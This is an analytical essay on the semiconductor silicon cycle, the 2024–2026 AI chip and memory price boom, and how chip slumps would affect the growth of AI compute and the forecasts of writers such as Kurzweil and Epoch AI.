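*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and several other rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. It used each rule to forecast costs from the data available at a past date, then compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. The two rules made similar forecasts because total output had grown roughly exponentially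 in almost every case.

We can learn little about slumps from this result because, as Nagy and colleagues note, yearly output rarely fell much for the technologies in their database. Their test shows that both rules work during growth, when they are hardest to distinguish.

Adding up all past production tends to smooth out even large swings in yearly output. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the yearly growth of DRAM output typically differed from its average by about 25 percentage points, in logarithmic terms, while the growth of total output differed from its average by only 13. Across 51 technologies, Wright's law again beat Moore's law only slightly, even though its forecasts used the actual figures for future output, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

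Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, addressed what happens after a bad year. They treated Moore's law as a *random walk with drift*:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + average change + shock

In the random walk model, a shock permanently changes the level of cost. After a bad year, cost falls at its normal rate again, but from a higher point. In the older version of Moore's law, cost returns to a fixed trend line, so unusually fast progress has to follow a bad year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. If slumps behave like other shocks, the industry does not usually make up the progress it loses during them.

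The normal variation in DRAM costs is large enough to hide such a loss. Farmer and Lafond's figures imply that the cost of DRAM fell by about 36% in an average year, by 7% in a year one standard deviation worse, and by 56% in a year one standard deviation better. The drop from 35% to 17% in the example above is smaller than this variation, so the data on past slumps can't rule out a modest slowdown.

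World War II provides a better test, because American military output rose quickly and then fell. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses data on ships, aircraft, vehicles and more than 500 other military products. Battlefield needs determined most orders, which reduces a common problem in testing Wright's law. In ordinary markets, cheaper products attract more buyers, so low costs can cause high output as well as result from it.

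"Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down? World War II as a Natural Experiment" found that experience and the passage of time each accounted for about half of the fall in the cost of military products. Ford's output of one armored car, for example, fell sharply after September 1943, but the labor needed per car kept falling. An earlier study of a Boeing bomber plant had found that productivity stopped growing when output was cut back, but this did not hold across the wider data.

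If the same split applied to chips, the 32% fall in output would slow the yearly decline in cost to about 80% of its normal rate. If output stayed at the lower level for ten years, the rate would average about 73% of normal. This is a reasonable middle estimate, but it is uncertain because the effect of experience varied widely between products and weapons factories differ from fabs in many ways.

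### Weaker demand for general-purpose processors

A long fall in demand could also slow progress by reducing the money available for research and fabs. Thompson and Spanuth argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that this has begun to happen to general-purpose processors, or CPUs. For decades, CPU sales paid for the development of better CPUs, which attracted more buyers. As improvement slows, people keep their computers longer and some users switch to specialized chips, so CPU makers have less money for the next improvement.

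Slower CPU progress makes specialized chips a better investment, because CPUs take longer to catch up with them. Thompson and Spanuth calculate that when CPUs improved by 48% a year, designing a chip twice as fast as a CPU paid off only if the buyer needed about a million of them. At 8% a year, 81,000 were enough. For a chip 100 times as fast, the number fell from 83,000 to 15,000.

The 8% rate for 2008 to 2013 is open to dispute. Byrne and colleagues prefer a price index that shows performance per dollar growing by about 75% a year over that period. If they are right, CPUs were still improving too quickly for specialized chips to gain much of this advantage.

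Thompson and Spanuth's other concern is the cost of fabs. The cost of staying at the leading edge, including the development of new manufacturing processes, rose 13% a year, while chip sales grew only 5%. Chipmakers coped because their competitors dropped out. The number of companies with leading-edge fabs fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by 2014–16, so the average company's share of the market grew about 14% a year. That growth can't continue once only one company is left, which Thompson and Spanuth calculated would happen between 2026 and 2032 if existing trends continued. They expected the trends to end sooner, and argued that chipmakers would have to introduce new generations much more slowly.

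AI chips have since brought in far more money. Had the industry's sales grown 5% a year from $343 billion in 2016, they would reach about $560 billion in 2026, less than a third of what WSTS now expects. CPU designers also benefit, because the same leading-edge fabs can make both kinds of chip. But spending has become concentrated. In April, van Gerven reported that TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, while most other foundries expected flat or lower spending.

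The timing also suggests that weak demand did not start the slowdown in CPU progress. Clock speeds stalled around 2004, but PC shipments kept rising until about 2011. Shipments then fell for years, yet Intel's desktop processors improved as fast in 2013–16 as they had in 2005–12. Weak PC sales may have contributed to Intel's later delays, but they had no clear effect on performance up to 2016. Thompson and Spanuth describe a plausible way for a sustained decline to slow progress, but their argument explains what happens after a slowdown begins better than it explains what causes one.

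### Recent progress in AI chips

Progress in graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once and do most AI work, has stayed fast. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers GPUs released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance doubled every 1.67 years in 32-bit arithmetic and every 1.43 years in the less precise 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Memory capacity and data transfer speed each took more than three years to double.

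Prices rose too, doubling about every five years. Subtracting that increase gives a rough rate for price-performance in 32-bit arithmetic:

1/1.67 − 1/5.03 = 0.40 doublings a year

That is one doubling every 2.5 years, or every two years for 16-bit arithmetic. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, gives almost the same figures, with a doubling every 2.5 years for all GPUs and every 2.1 years for those used in machine learning. These long-run averages include the years around the 2009 slump but can't isolate its effect.

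Using more recent data on actual purchases, Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers got per dollar of AI chips grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate uses chips' theoretical peak performance, so gains in practice may have been different. It also counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what they cost to procure, which makes them look cheaper than the chips Nvidia sells at a large profit.

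Price-performance improved in bursts. Quarterly spending on the AI chips in Epoch AI's data rose about sevenfold between early 2023 and mid-2024, from $3.8 billion to $26.9 billion, but price-performance grew only about 6% a year. Buyers spent most of the money on the same Nvidia chips, the H100 and H200, whose prices barely fell. Price-performance began to double yearly once Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, reached buyers in late 2024. By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for almost four-fifths of spending.

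The extra revenue did not make computing cheaper right away, because buyers had to wait for a new generation of chips. A collapse in revenue could also take time to have an effect. Chips already close to production would probably still arrive on time, and any damage from research cuts would appear in later generations.

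## The AI chip boom of 2024 to 2026 and what a slump would look like

World chip sales grew 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Libnanews reported that on December 1, 2026, WSTS forecast that sales would grow 127% in 2026, from $796 billion to $1.80 trillion, and reach $2.60 trillion in 2027. In 2000, the year before the worst crash on record, sales grew only about 37%.

The boom has been concentrated in memory and logic chips. In 2024 memory sales rose 79%, mostly a rebound from the previous slump, and logic sales rose 21%, while sales of analog chips and sensors fell, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025). WSTS expects memory and logic to account for about 95% of the increase in chip sales in 2026.

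### A year of revisions

WSTS has sharply raised its forecast for 2026. The June figures below come from its *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) and the August figures from its *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026). All are in billions of dollars.

| Date | Total for 2026 | Memory | All other chips | Total for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
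| December 2025 | 975 | 295 | 681 | – |
| June 2026 | 1,511 | 804 | 707 | 1,914 |
| August 2026 | 1,655 | about 925 | about 730 | about 2,100 |
| December 2026 | 1,803 | 1,023 | 780 | 2,599 |

For the August row, WSTS recalculated its June forecast with actual second-quarter sales and kept the same growth assumptions for later quarters.

WSTS raised its forecast of 2026 chip sales by $828 billion in twelve months, more than the whole industry sold in 2025. Memory accounts for 88% of the increase. The forecast for all other chips rose 15%, which is a typical forecast error for this industry.

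Memory prices explain the miss. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 93% to 98% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Silicon Almanac's *The memory cycle*, which cites the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce. They rose about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, according to TrendForce figures in IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). Together, these increases raised prices roughly fivefold in nine months.

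The forecast for 2027 looks more extreme than it is, because most of the growth has already happened. Sales were $702 billion in the first half of 2026 and $518 billion in the third quarter, so the forecast for the full year leaves $583 billion for the fourth. If sales then stayed at that level throughout 2027, the year's total would be:

4 × 583 = $2,332 billion

That is 29% more than in 2026, even with no growth from one quarter to the next. This effect accounts for about two-thirds of the increase that WSTS forecasts for 2027. It also means yearly totals will be slow to show a downturn. Even if quarterly sales peak in early 2027, the year could still set a record by a wide margin.

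### Prices, chips and computing power

Sales have grown far faster than the number of chips. Metodiev (2026), in *Semiconductor Market Outlook*, a forecast from TechInsights, expected DRAM sales to rise 288% in 2026 while the number of bits shipped rose 19%. The average price per bit would therefore more than triple:

3.88 ÷ 1.19 = 3.26

For flash memory, the same calculation gives a price 3.8 times as high as in 2025.

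The next table compares sales with several measures of quantity. The wafer figure is from SEMI, and the last row is an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI.

| Measure | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Chip sales in dollars, 2026 (WSTS) | 127% |
| Integrated circuits shipped, 2026 (Metodiev) | 11% |
| DRAM bits shipped, 2026 (Metodiev) | 19% |
| Flash bits shipped, 2026 (Metodiev) | 15% |
| Silicon wafer area, year to the third quarter of 2026 (SEMI) | 13% |
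| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 (Epoch AI) | about 150% |

In *Dr. Strange-AI-Guys, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, another TechInsights analyst, Hutcheson, puts the growth of the chip market at only 11% in constant dollars. The firm forecasts the same growth in the number of chips, so Hutcheson may have held the average price per chip fixed. If so, the 11% leaves out improvements in the chips and understates the growth of real output.

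Epoch AI's estimate does count those improvements, but only for AI chips. Production of AI chips can grow much faster than the rest of the industry because it uses a small part of the industry's manufacturing capacity. The most advanced production lines account for only 20% to 30% of contract manufacturers' capacity, according to Evertiq's *AI boom set to push memory revenues far beyond foundry market* (2026). Growth in AI computing power has slowed since 2023, when the amount sold each quarter was rising about sixfold a year.

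The total computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory as well as arithmetic, grew 4.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, in Epoch AI's model, one of the newest Blackwell chips can serve eight times as many agent requests as the older H200, but the next generation will serve only about 2.2 times as many as that Blackwell chip. The model overestimates absolute speed. When Epoch AI checked its predictions against a real AI model, the chip handled about half the predicted load.

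Memory makers have moved production toward AI servers, which leaves less for other buyers, and phone and PC makers can't easily pass on a tripling of memory prices. PC shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 20% lower than a year earlier and smartphone shipments 22% lower, according to figures from the research firm IDC in 钛媒体's *老黄回归，存储下跌，半导体的繁荣周期还有多久？* (2026). In June, Metodiev still expected both to grow 1% over the year.

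### Has the silicon cycle ended?

Gartner thinks AI has permanently changed the industry. In August, it forecast that AI data centers would account for more than 53% of chip revenue by 2030, up from 36.5% in 2026 (Gartner, 2026). One of its analysts said AI had "fundamentally changed the dynamics of the memory market" (IT-Online, *Semiconductor revenue on track to hit $1,6trn this year*, 2026). TrendForce argued in February that this memory boom differs from the 2017–19 boom because AI companies now need memory mainly to serve users rather than to train models, and this need is continuous.

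Hutcheson expects chip sales to grow 15% to 25% a year through 2035. For decades, chipmakers passed nearly all the benefits of Moore's law to customers as lower prices, so chips remained a tiny, steady share of the world economy. Hutcheson argues that the end of Moore's law and the rise of a few giant buyers now let chipmakers keep more of the value. But Metodiev, at the same firm, expects growth of only 8.1% a year from 2026 to 2036. That rate is lower partly because it starts from a year of inflated memory prices, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two forecasts.

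The best-known skeptic is Malcolm Penn of the research firm Future Horizons. In January, he forecast growth of about 12% for 2026 and said of predictions of a trillion-dollar market that "this is not going to happen," according to *Warning signs for semiconductor market in AI boom* (Flaherty, 2026). Sales passed $1.2 trillion in the first nine months. Penn had argued that the industry lacked the capacity, and he was right about that. Future Horizons (2026) reported in August that the number of chips shipped in the first half was up 12.1%. His forecast failed because average prices rose 79.8%.

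Future Horizons now calls a fall in prices inevitable and says a fall in total chip sales is "not out of the question." It relies on an old rule of thumb that the average price of a chip doesn't rise in the long run. That rule isn't fully reliable, because a shift toward large AI processors could raise the average permanently. The argument is much stronger for memory, because the product is nearly the same as it was a year ago.

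Most of the optimists also expect memory prices to fall. In April, Gartner called the price rises "profound, but not perennial" and expected no real relief until late 2027, according to Network World's *AI is turning the semiconductor market into a $1.6 trillion industry* (2026). In TrendForce's main forecast, from late November, ordinary DRAM prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the start of 2028. In its pessimistic case, they start falling a quarter earlier and fall further in 2028, as 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026) reported. Forecasters disagree mainly about whether demand for AI chips will hold up when memory prices fall.

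One reason for doubt is that so few companies do the buying. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that capital spending by the big cloud companies will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. If two or three of them cut back, no other group of customers could replace the lost demand.

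Smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds, are more vulnerable. Nvidia helps finance their purchases of its chips, and TrendForce warns that Nvidia may cut back this financing. This resembles 2000, when phone and internet companies depended on lenders who then stopped lending. The risk is smaller so far because the five largest owners hold most of the computing power. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader worry among economists and investors that technology companies, like railroad and internet companies before them, are spending on AI faster than they can profit from it.

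Companies are also planning new factories. In June, Samsung, SK Hynix and the internet company Naver announced plans for $880 billion of chip plants and data centers, more than half of South Korea's annual GDP, according to Gray's *Korea’s Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion* (2026). The Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding with state support. On November 19, TrendForce predicted a glut of flash memory in 2027 because all the main producers were investing at once, which is also how the DRAM glut of 2007 began.

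Hutcheson replies that purchases of chipmaking equipment have grown slowly for such a boom. Metodiev expected equipment sales to rise 27% in 2026, to $215 billion, whereas chipmakers' spending on equipment nearly doubled in 2000. But growth in equipment billings is accelerating. They were up 23% from a year earlier in the second quarter, according to SEMI (2026), and 45% in the third. Machines ordered now will mostly produce chips in 2027 and 2028, when TrendForce expects supply to loosen.

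Analysts disagree most about data centers. After voters backed critics of data centers in the November elections, Morgan Stanley predicted that about five gigawatts of the American capacity planned for 2028, a fifth of the total, would be delayed until 2029, according to 钛媒体. The article argues that this delay could coincide with a wave of new memory supply and cause a "semiconductor ice age" in 2028. Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks instead that American power supply will not be a problem and that the supply of advanced chipmaking machines will be the main limit by 2030 (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, 2026). Delaying a fifth of new capacity by one year would slow orders but not end them, so a slump that severe would also require an oversupply of memory.

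Memory makers have some protection they lacked in earlier cycles. Cloud companies have signed multiyear contracts, and price caps in such contracts covered nearly half of DRAM purchases by late 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Caps help buyers, however, and the contracts will protect sellers in a glut only if they also bind buyers to minimum prices or volumes and sellers are willing to enforce those terms against their largest customers.

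Chip stocks have already fallen sharply once without a slump following. Between June 22 and July 16, SK Hynix shares fell 38%, Samsung's fell 29% and Micron's fell about a third. DRAM revenue then rose 24.5% in the third quarter, to $192.6 billion.

The evidence for strong long-term demand is good, but it doesn't show that the silicon cycle has ended. Fabs still take years to build. Memory prices are likely to fall by 2028. Purchases of AI chips could also fall, but that is much harder to predict, and the two declines would affect computing very differently.

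### A fall as deep as 2001

Suppose world chip sales reach the $2,599 billion that WSTS forecasts for 2027 and then fall 32% in 2028, as they did in 2001:

2,599 × 0.68 = $1,767 billion

Sales would be 2% below the 2026 forecast but still more than twice their 2025 level. The dollar loss would be larger than the industry's total sales in 2025.

Growth afterward would determine whether this became a sustained decline. The table assumes steady growth from 2028 at four rates: the industry's average from 1995 to 2024, Metodiev's long-term forecast, and the two ends of Hutcheson's range.

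| Yearly growth after 2028 | First year above 2027 | Years below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2036 | 8 |
| 8.1% | 2033 | 5 |
| 15% | 2031 | 3 |
| 25% | 2030 | 2 |

At the growth rate TechInsights forecasts, a repeat of 2001 would just meet the five-year test for a sustained decline, the first in worldwide dollar sales since WSTS records began. Sales grew much faster than 8% in the first year of past rebounds, which suggests an earlier recovery. But past peaks did not include a fivefold rise in DRAM prices, and sales could stay below such a peak for years even if the industry were otherwise healthy.

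The effect on computing would be a slowdown. Suppose spending on AI chips also fell 32%. If computing power per dollar kept growing at the 49% a year that Epoch AI estimated, buyers would get about as much new computing power as in the year before:

0.68 × 1.49 = 1.01

The total stock would keep growing. If it was growing 2.6-fold a year before the slump, then 62% of it was less than a year old:

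1 − 1/2.6 = 0.62

If no chips were taken out of service, adding the same amount again would increase the stock by about 62%, compared with 160% the year before. The stock would then double in about 17 months instead of nine. Even if spending on AI chips fell by two-thirds, the stock would grow by around 30%.

These figures depend on a new generation of chips arriving on time, because price-performance improves in bursts. They also cover only one bad year, and a longer slump would cut spending on the research and fabs that later generations of chips need.

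### Memory prices halve

A similar fall in sales could happen with no loss of computing capacity at all. Suppose memory makers ship exactly as many bits as WSTS's forecast for 2027 assumes, but at half the price. Memory sales would drop from $1,535 billion to $767 billion, and the total would be:

2,599 − 767 = $1,832 billion

World chip sales would fall 30%, almost as much as in 2001, in one of the worst chip slumps in history. But the fall would come from lower prices. Buyers would receive the same processors and the same amount of memory, so the number of working AI servers would be no lower than if prices had held.

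A halving of memory prices is not an extreme assumption. On Metodiev's figures, the average DRAM price per bit in 2027 will be about 4.3 times its 2025 level, so it would still be more than double that level after halving. If memory prices returned to their 2025 level and shipments stayed at their 2027 level, total chip sales would fall by almost half. Falling memory prices also reduced total chip sales in 2019, but by less.

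Cheaper memory could even speed up the growth of computing. TrendForce estimates that memory will take 68% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2027. If its price halved, everything they had planned to buy would cost 66% as much:

0.68 ÷ 2 + 0.32 = 0.66

The same budget would then pay for about 50% more equipment, but factories couldn't supply that much more at short notice. Memory already limits the number of AI chips. IT之家 reported that Nvidia was considering cutting the memory in each of its planned Rubin Ultra processors by a third, because the same supply of DRAM could then support up to 50% more of them. If new fabs brought prices down, they would also ease this shortage. But a price drop caused by cloud companies canceling orders would suggest that shipments were about to fall too.

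A fall in memory prices alone would do its damage later. Memory makers would probably cut spending on new fabs, as they have in most slumps, and the supply of memory would grow more slowly two or three years afterward.

Metodiev's forecast includes a gradual version of this scenario for flash. In this forecast, flash sales fall 47%, from $460 billion in 2027 to $244 billion in 2031, while the number of bits shipped more than doubles. If sales stayed below the 2027 peak for one more year, the fall would count as a sustained decline in dollar sales.

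## How forecasters have used the record

Most long-range forecasts of computing include no slumps. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil makes the best-known case for leaving them out. He argues that the computing power a dollar buys has grown exponentially for more than a century, through wars and depressions. Forecasters of AI have since separated the money people spend on computing from the computing each dollar buys, which lets them estimate the effect of a slump.

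### Kurzweil's smooth curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, the points curved slightly upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law was therefore only the latest stage of a trend that began with electromechanical calculators.

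Kurzweil said in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009) that the Great Depression, the world wars and the Cold War had not visibly affected the curve. At a live event for the film *Transcendent Man*, he said the same of the then-recent recession. The venture investor Steve Jurvetson extended the chart in *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023) and called progress in computing "exogenous to the economy," meaning that economic events do not affect it. He accepts that computer companies' revenues and profits can fluctuate wildly, but advises businesses to assume that the trend will continue for another 20 years.

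### A chart with no machines from the Depression

Kurzweil's chart can't show what the Depression did to computing, because none of its machines date from the Depression. His list goes from the National Ellis 3000, a mechanical calculator from 1928, to the Zuse 2, a 1939 relay computer by the German engineer Konrad Zuse. It also has no machines between 1911 and 1919, which covers all of World War I.

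Two points eleven years apart give only the average growth between them. Suppose progress stopped completely from 1929 to 1933, and price-performance otherwise doubled every three years. It would have risen fivefold between the two machines instead of about 13-fold:

2^(7/3) = 5.0

2^(11/3) = 12.7

The four-year halt would have left the later machine 2.5 times worse than the trend. Kurzweil's fitted curve covers more than 14 powers of ten, so on a chart 20 centimeters high, the machine's point would be about half a centimeter below the curve.

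The data are far too rough to reveal such a gap. The first machine on the list, dated 1900, is the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and never completed. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, the source list for a 2005 version of the chart, consists mainly of online timelines, museum sites, magazine articles and books. Grace (2017), a researcher at AI Impacts, found conflicting figures even for recent hardware, and suggested that long-run charts work because an error of three powers of ten in each point matters little when the trend covers ten or fifteen. An error that large is 400 times the effect of the four-year halt.

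Researchers also disagree about how fast computing improved before World War II.

| Source | Period | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's fitted curve | 1900–1940 | about 6,000-fold, per dollar |
| Moravec | 1900–1940 | 1,000-fold, in speed |
| *The Progress of Computing* | the century before the war | perhaps tenfold, in efficiency |

The second row comes from *ROBOT* (1998), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the third from *The Progress of Computing*, an early draft by the economist William Nordhaus. The final version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, reports a major break in the trend around World War II. According to the draft, computing power then grew by close to 50% a year until 2002. If Nordhaus is right, the Depression had hardly any exponential trend to interrupt, and growth accelerated sharply around the time of the war. Governments paid for several of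 the machines on Kurzweil's list from those years, including Britain's Colossus and America's ENIAC.

*Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates on his work, quotes a more recent version of his claim, which starts in 1939. The later start avoids the weakest data but also leaves out the Depression.

For the chip industry's own slumps, there is better evidence than this chart. New generations of chips arrived on schedule in 1985, 2001 and 2009, which supports Kurzweil. But the price of DRAM fell 25% a year from 1985 to 1990, after falling 43% a year in the previous five years. By 1990 memory cost nearly four times as much as it would have at the earlier rate:

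0.75⁵ ÷ 0.57⁵ = 3.9

Buyers would certainly have noticed a fourfold difference, but it would be hard to see on a chart covering 14 powers of ten.

The choice of measure matters as much as the scale. In an account of a Kurzweil talk published by the Long Now Foundation (2005), the writer was impressed that the dot-com crash did not appear on a curve of American e-commerce revenue. That curve mainly reflects shoppers moving online, whereas world chip sales fell by about a third in the same crash.

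### What Kurzweil's equations imply

Kurzweil has another reason to ignore slumps. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes recessions as a weak cycle on top of exponential growth and says that after each one the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without the recession.

That requires much more than passing the old peak. World chip sales grew about 17% a year between the peaks of 1984 and 1995. If they had returned to that trend by 2004, they would have been almost $600 billion:

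144 × 1.17⁹ = 592

Actual sales were $213 billion. By the five-year test, they had recovered from the crash of 2001, but they had not returned to their earlier trend. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk model, technology costs also do not return to their earlier trend after a bad year.

Kurzweil's own equations also make progress depend on spending. They use *V* for computing power per dollar, *W* for knowledge about building computers, and *N* for the money spent on computing:

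V = c₁ × W

rate of change of W = c₂ × N × V

More knowledge produces better computers, and more computing produces knowledge faster. Combining the equations gives:

growth rate of V = c₁ × c₂ × N

In these equations, the growth rate is proportional to spending. If spending fell 32%, a doubling that normally took 12 months would take about 18, so a long slump would slow progress considerably.

The equations fit Kurzweil's own data poorly. In his fitted curve, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, so under the equations spending should have risen by the same factor, or 1.2% a year. The appendix puts spending at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, which would imply roughly $300 billion a year in 1900. Spending must have grown far more than that. Progress therefore probably depends much less on spending than the equations imply, but the chart can't show how much less.

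### Earlier AI forecasters

Kurzweil extended the claim beyond computing power. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, quote two versions of it. *The Singularity Is Near* applies exponential growth to "every aspect" of information technology, while his later book *How to Create a Mind* limits it to basic measures of price-performance and capacity. The broad version is wrong because processor clock speeds have been flat since about 2004. The narrower version has had exceptions too, such as DRAM prices, which did not fall from 2011 to 2016.

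AI forecasters used such trends to estimate when computers would match the human brain. Moravec thought the pace of improvement would make humanlike robots possible before the middle of the twenty-first century. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer. According to AI Impacts, they found that the number of instructions per second a computer could carry out for each dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, or 51% a year.

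At that pace, a two-year halt would leave computers about 2.3 times less powerful per dollar than expected. But forecasters were far less certain about how much computing a brain requires. Kurzweil's appendix gives 10¹⁶ calculations per second for reproducing the brain's functions and 10¹⁹ for simulating its neurons in more detail. The gap is three powers of ten, or about 17 years of progress at Sandberg and Bostrom's rate:

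3 × 5.6 = 16.8

Leaving out slumps of a year or two was reasonable given that much uncertainty about the target, but it is harder to defend in a forecast covering the next five years.

Slower technical progress turned out to be a bigger problem for these forecasts than slumps. Grace found in 2017 that computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years over the previous two decades, but the latest data suggested about every twelve years. Grace presented the twelve-year figure as tentative because measures disagreed. Epoch AI later estimated that computing per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for the graphics chips used in machine learning, which is a tenfold gain about every seven years.

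Kurzweil's fitted curve implies that computing per dollar would improve about a millionfold between 2005 and 2025, whereas Epoch AI's rate implies a gain of about 740-fold over 20 years. The world chip industry had no sustained decline in that period, so a forecaster could have predicted every slump correctly and still been wrong about computing per dollar by a factor of more than 1,000.

Jurvetson's chart suggests that the older trend held up better. It follows the best machine of each period and ends with specialized AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, which is designed for fast 8-bit calculations. These calculations are less precise than those of older computers, so counting the two equally would overstate progress in general computing. But 8-bit calculations are useful for AI, so a forecast of AI should give them some weight.

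### Splitting compute into money and price-performance

Forecasts of AI often start from *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train a model. They divide it into two factors:

training compute = spending on computing × calculations per dollar

An article from the time of GPT-4 in the magazine Asterisk uses a more detailed version, multiplying training time by the number of processor cores, their peak speed and the share of time they are busy. Money mainly buys more cores, while better technology raises the speed of each one. The article cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train the most advanced models grew about 100 million-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 5.3-fold a year. Price-performance for machine-learning chips grew only about 1.39-fold a year:

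5.3 ÷ 1.39 = 3.8

The remaining 3.8-fold yearly growth came mostly from higher spending, although developers also trained models for longer and used their chips more efficiently.

A slump reduces spending first, because customers can cancel orders within months, while new generations of chips usually still arrive. Forecasters can therefore estimate the effect of a two-year spending freeze by assuming that price-performance keeps growing at its usual rate.

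Take the computing power of new AI chips, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If price-performance accounts for 1.49 of that, spending accounts for 1.68. In two normal years, yearly purchases of computing power would grow 6.25-fold. With frozen spending, they would grow only 2.2-fold:

1.49² = 2.2

Once spending growth resumes, buyers need about 14 months to make up the difference:

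log(6.25 ÷ 2.22) ÷ log(2.5) = 1.13 years

From then on, purchases reach each level 14 months later than they otherwise would have. The same calculation gives a longer delay for the largest training runs, because their growth depended more on spending.

| Measure | Growth per year | From spending | From price-performance | Delay from a two-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5× | 1.68× | 1.49× | 14 months |
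| Compute used in the largest training runs, 2012–2023 | 5.3× | 3.8× | 1.39× | 19 months |

The delay is shorter than the freeze as long as chips keep improving. It would be longer if spending fell rather than froze. If AI chip spending dropped 32%, stayed there for two years and then resumed its old growth, the delay in the first row would be about 19 months. A rebound could shorten the delay, or remove it if spending returned to its old trend.

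A freeze might also slow later growth in price-performance. If that growth fell from 49% to 25% a year for two years, it would add about five months of delay. But a freeze in chip purchases would not directly limit the largest training runs, because developers could move chips they already own from serving users to training.

The effect on AI models would be smaller than the effect on compute. According to the scaling law that Asterisk cites, ten times as much compute reduces a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by about 11%. At the end of the freeze in the first row, buyers would get 2.8 times less new computing power than planned. If training compute fell short by the same factor, loss would be about 5% higher. Loss is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and better training methods could reduce it without more compute.

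### Forecasts of a compute slowdown

The Asterisk article predicted that physical limits, rather than an industry slump, would slow progress. As transistors shrink, they need less energy to switch, and eventually random heat can switch them by accident. The article forecast that chipmakers would reach this limit by about 2030, around the same time as the limit of printing circuits with light. In its pessimistic scenario, peak chip speed would rise 100-fold by 2030 and then stop rising. In a more favorable one, stacking circuits in layers would allow a 100,000-fold rise by 2040.

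The article's lowest forecast was based on limits in memory bandwidth. The speed at which DRAM could transfer data had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while processors had become 90,000 times faster. If developers would not let data transfers take more than twice as long, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. The article said GPT-5 might therefore not arrive until 2040, but OpenAI released it in 2025. A product's name is weak evidence of its training compute, but the miss is a reminder that developers can often find ways around a single bottleneck.

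A different argument for a slowdown after about 2028 is that spending will reach its limits. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing and increased its budget 3.8-fold a year would be spending about $800 billion a year after five years. Unless AI transforms the economy by then, spending will have to grow much more slowly, and most further growth in compute will have to come from better price-performance.

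Suppose spending stops growing altogether and price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year. A thousandfold increase in compute, which took about four years at the 2012–2023 rate, would take about 20:

log(1,000) ÷ log(5.3) = 4.1

log(1,000) ÷ log(1.4) = 20.5

If a slowdown began in 2028, growth that would otherwise have taken four years would therefore take until almost 2050. Computing could slow this much even if dollar sales stayed at their peak and no part of the industry shrank.

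The result depends on the 1.4-fold rate. One way to reach it is to assume that chips get 25% more computing from each unit of area every year, that cheaper manufacturing adds 5%, and that competition eventually cuts Nvidia's prices to a quarter of their present level. Over 20 years, the price cut would add about 7% a year:

1.25 × 1.05 × 1.07 = 1.40

But if Nvidia's profit is only about a quarter of the cost of a data center, eliminating that profit would cut the cost of computing power by only 25%, so each dollar would buy 1.33 times as much. The yearly rate would then be about 1.33, and a thousandfold increase would take 24 years. Cheaper buildings, networks or power equipment could raise the rate again.

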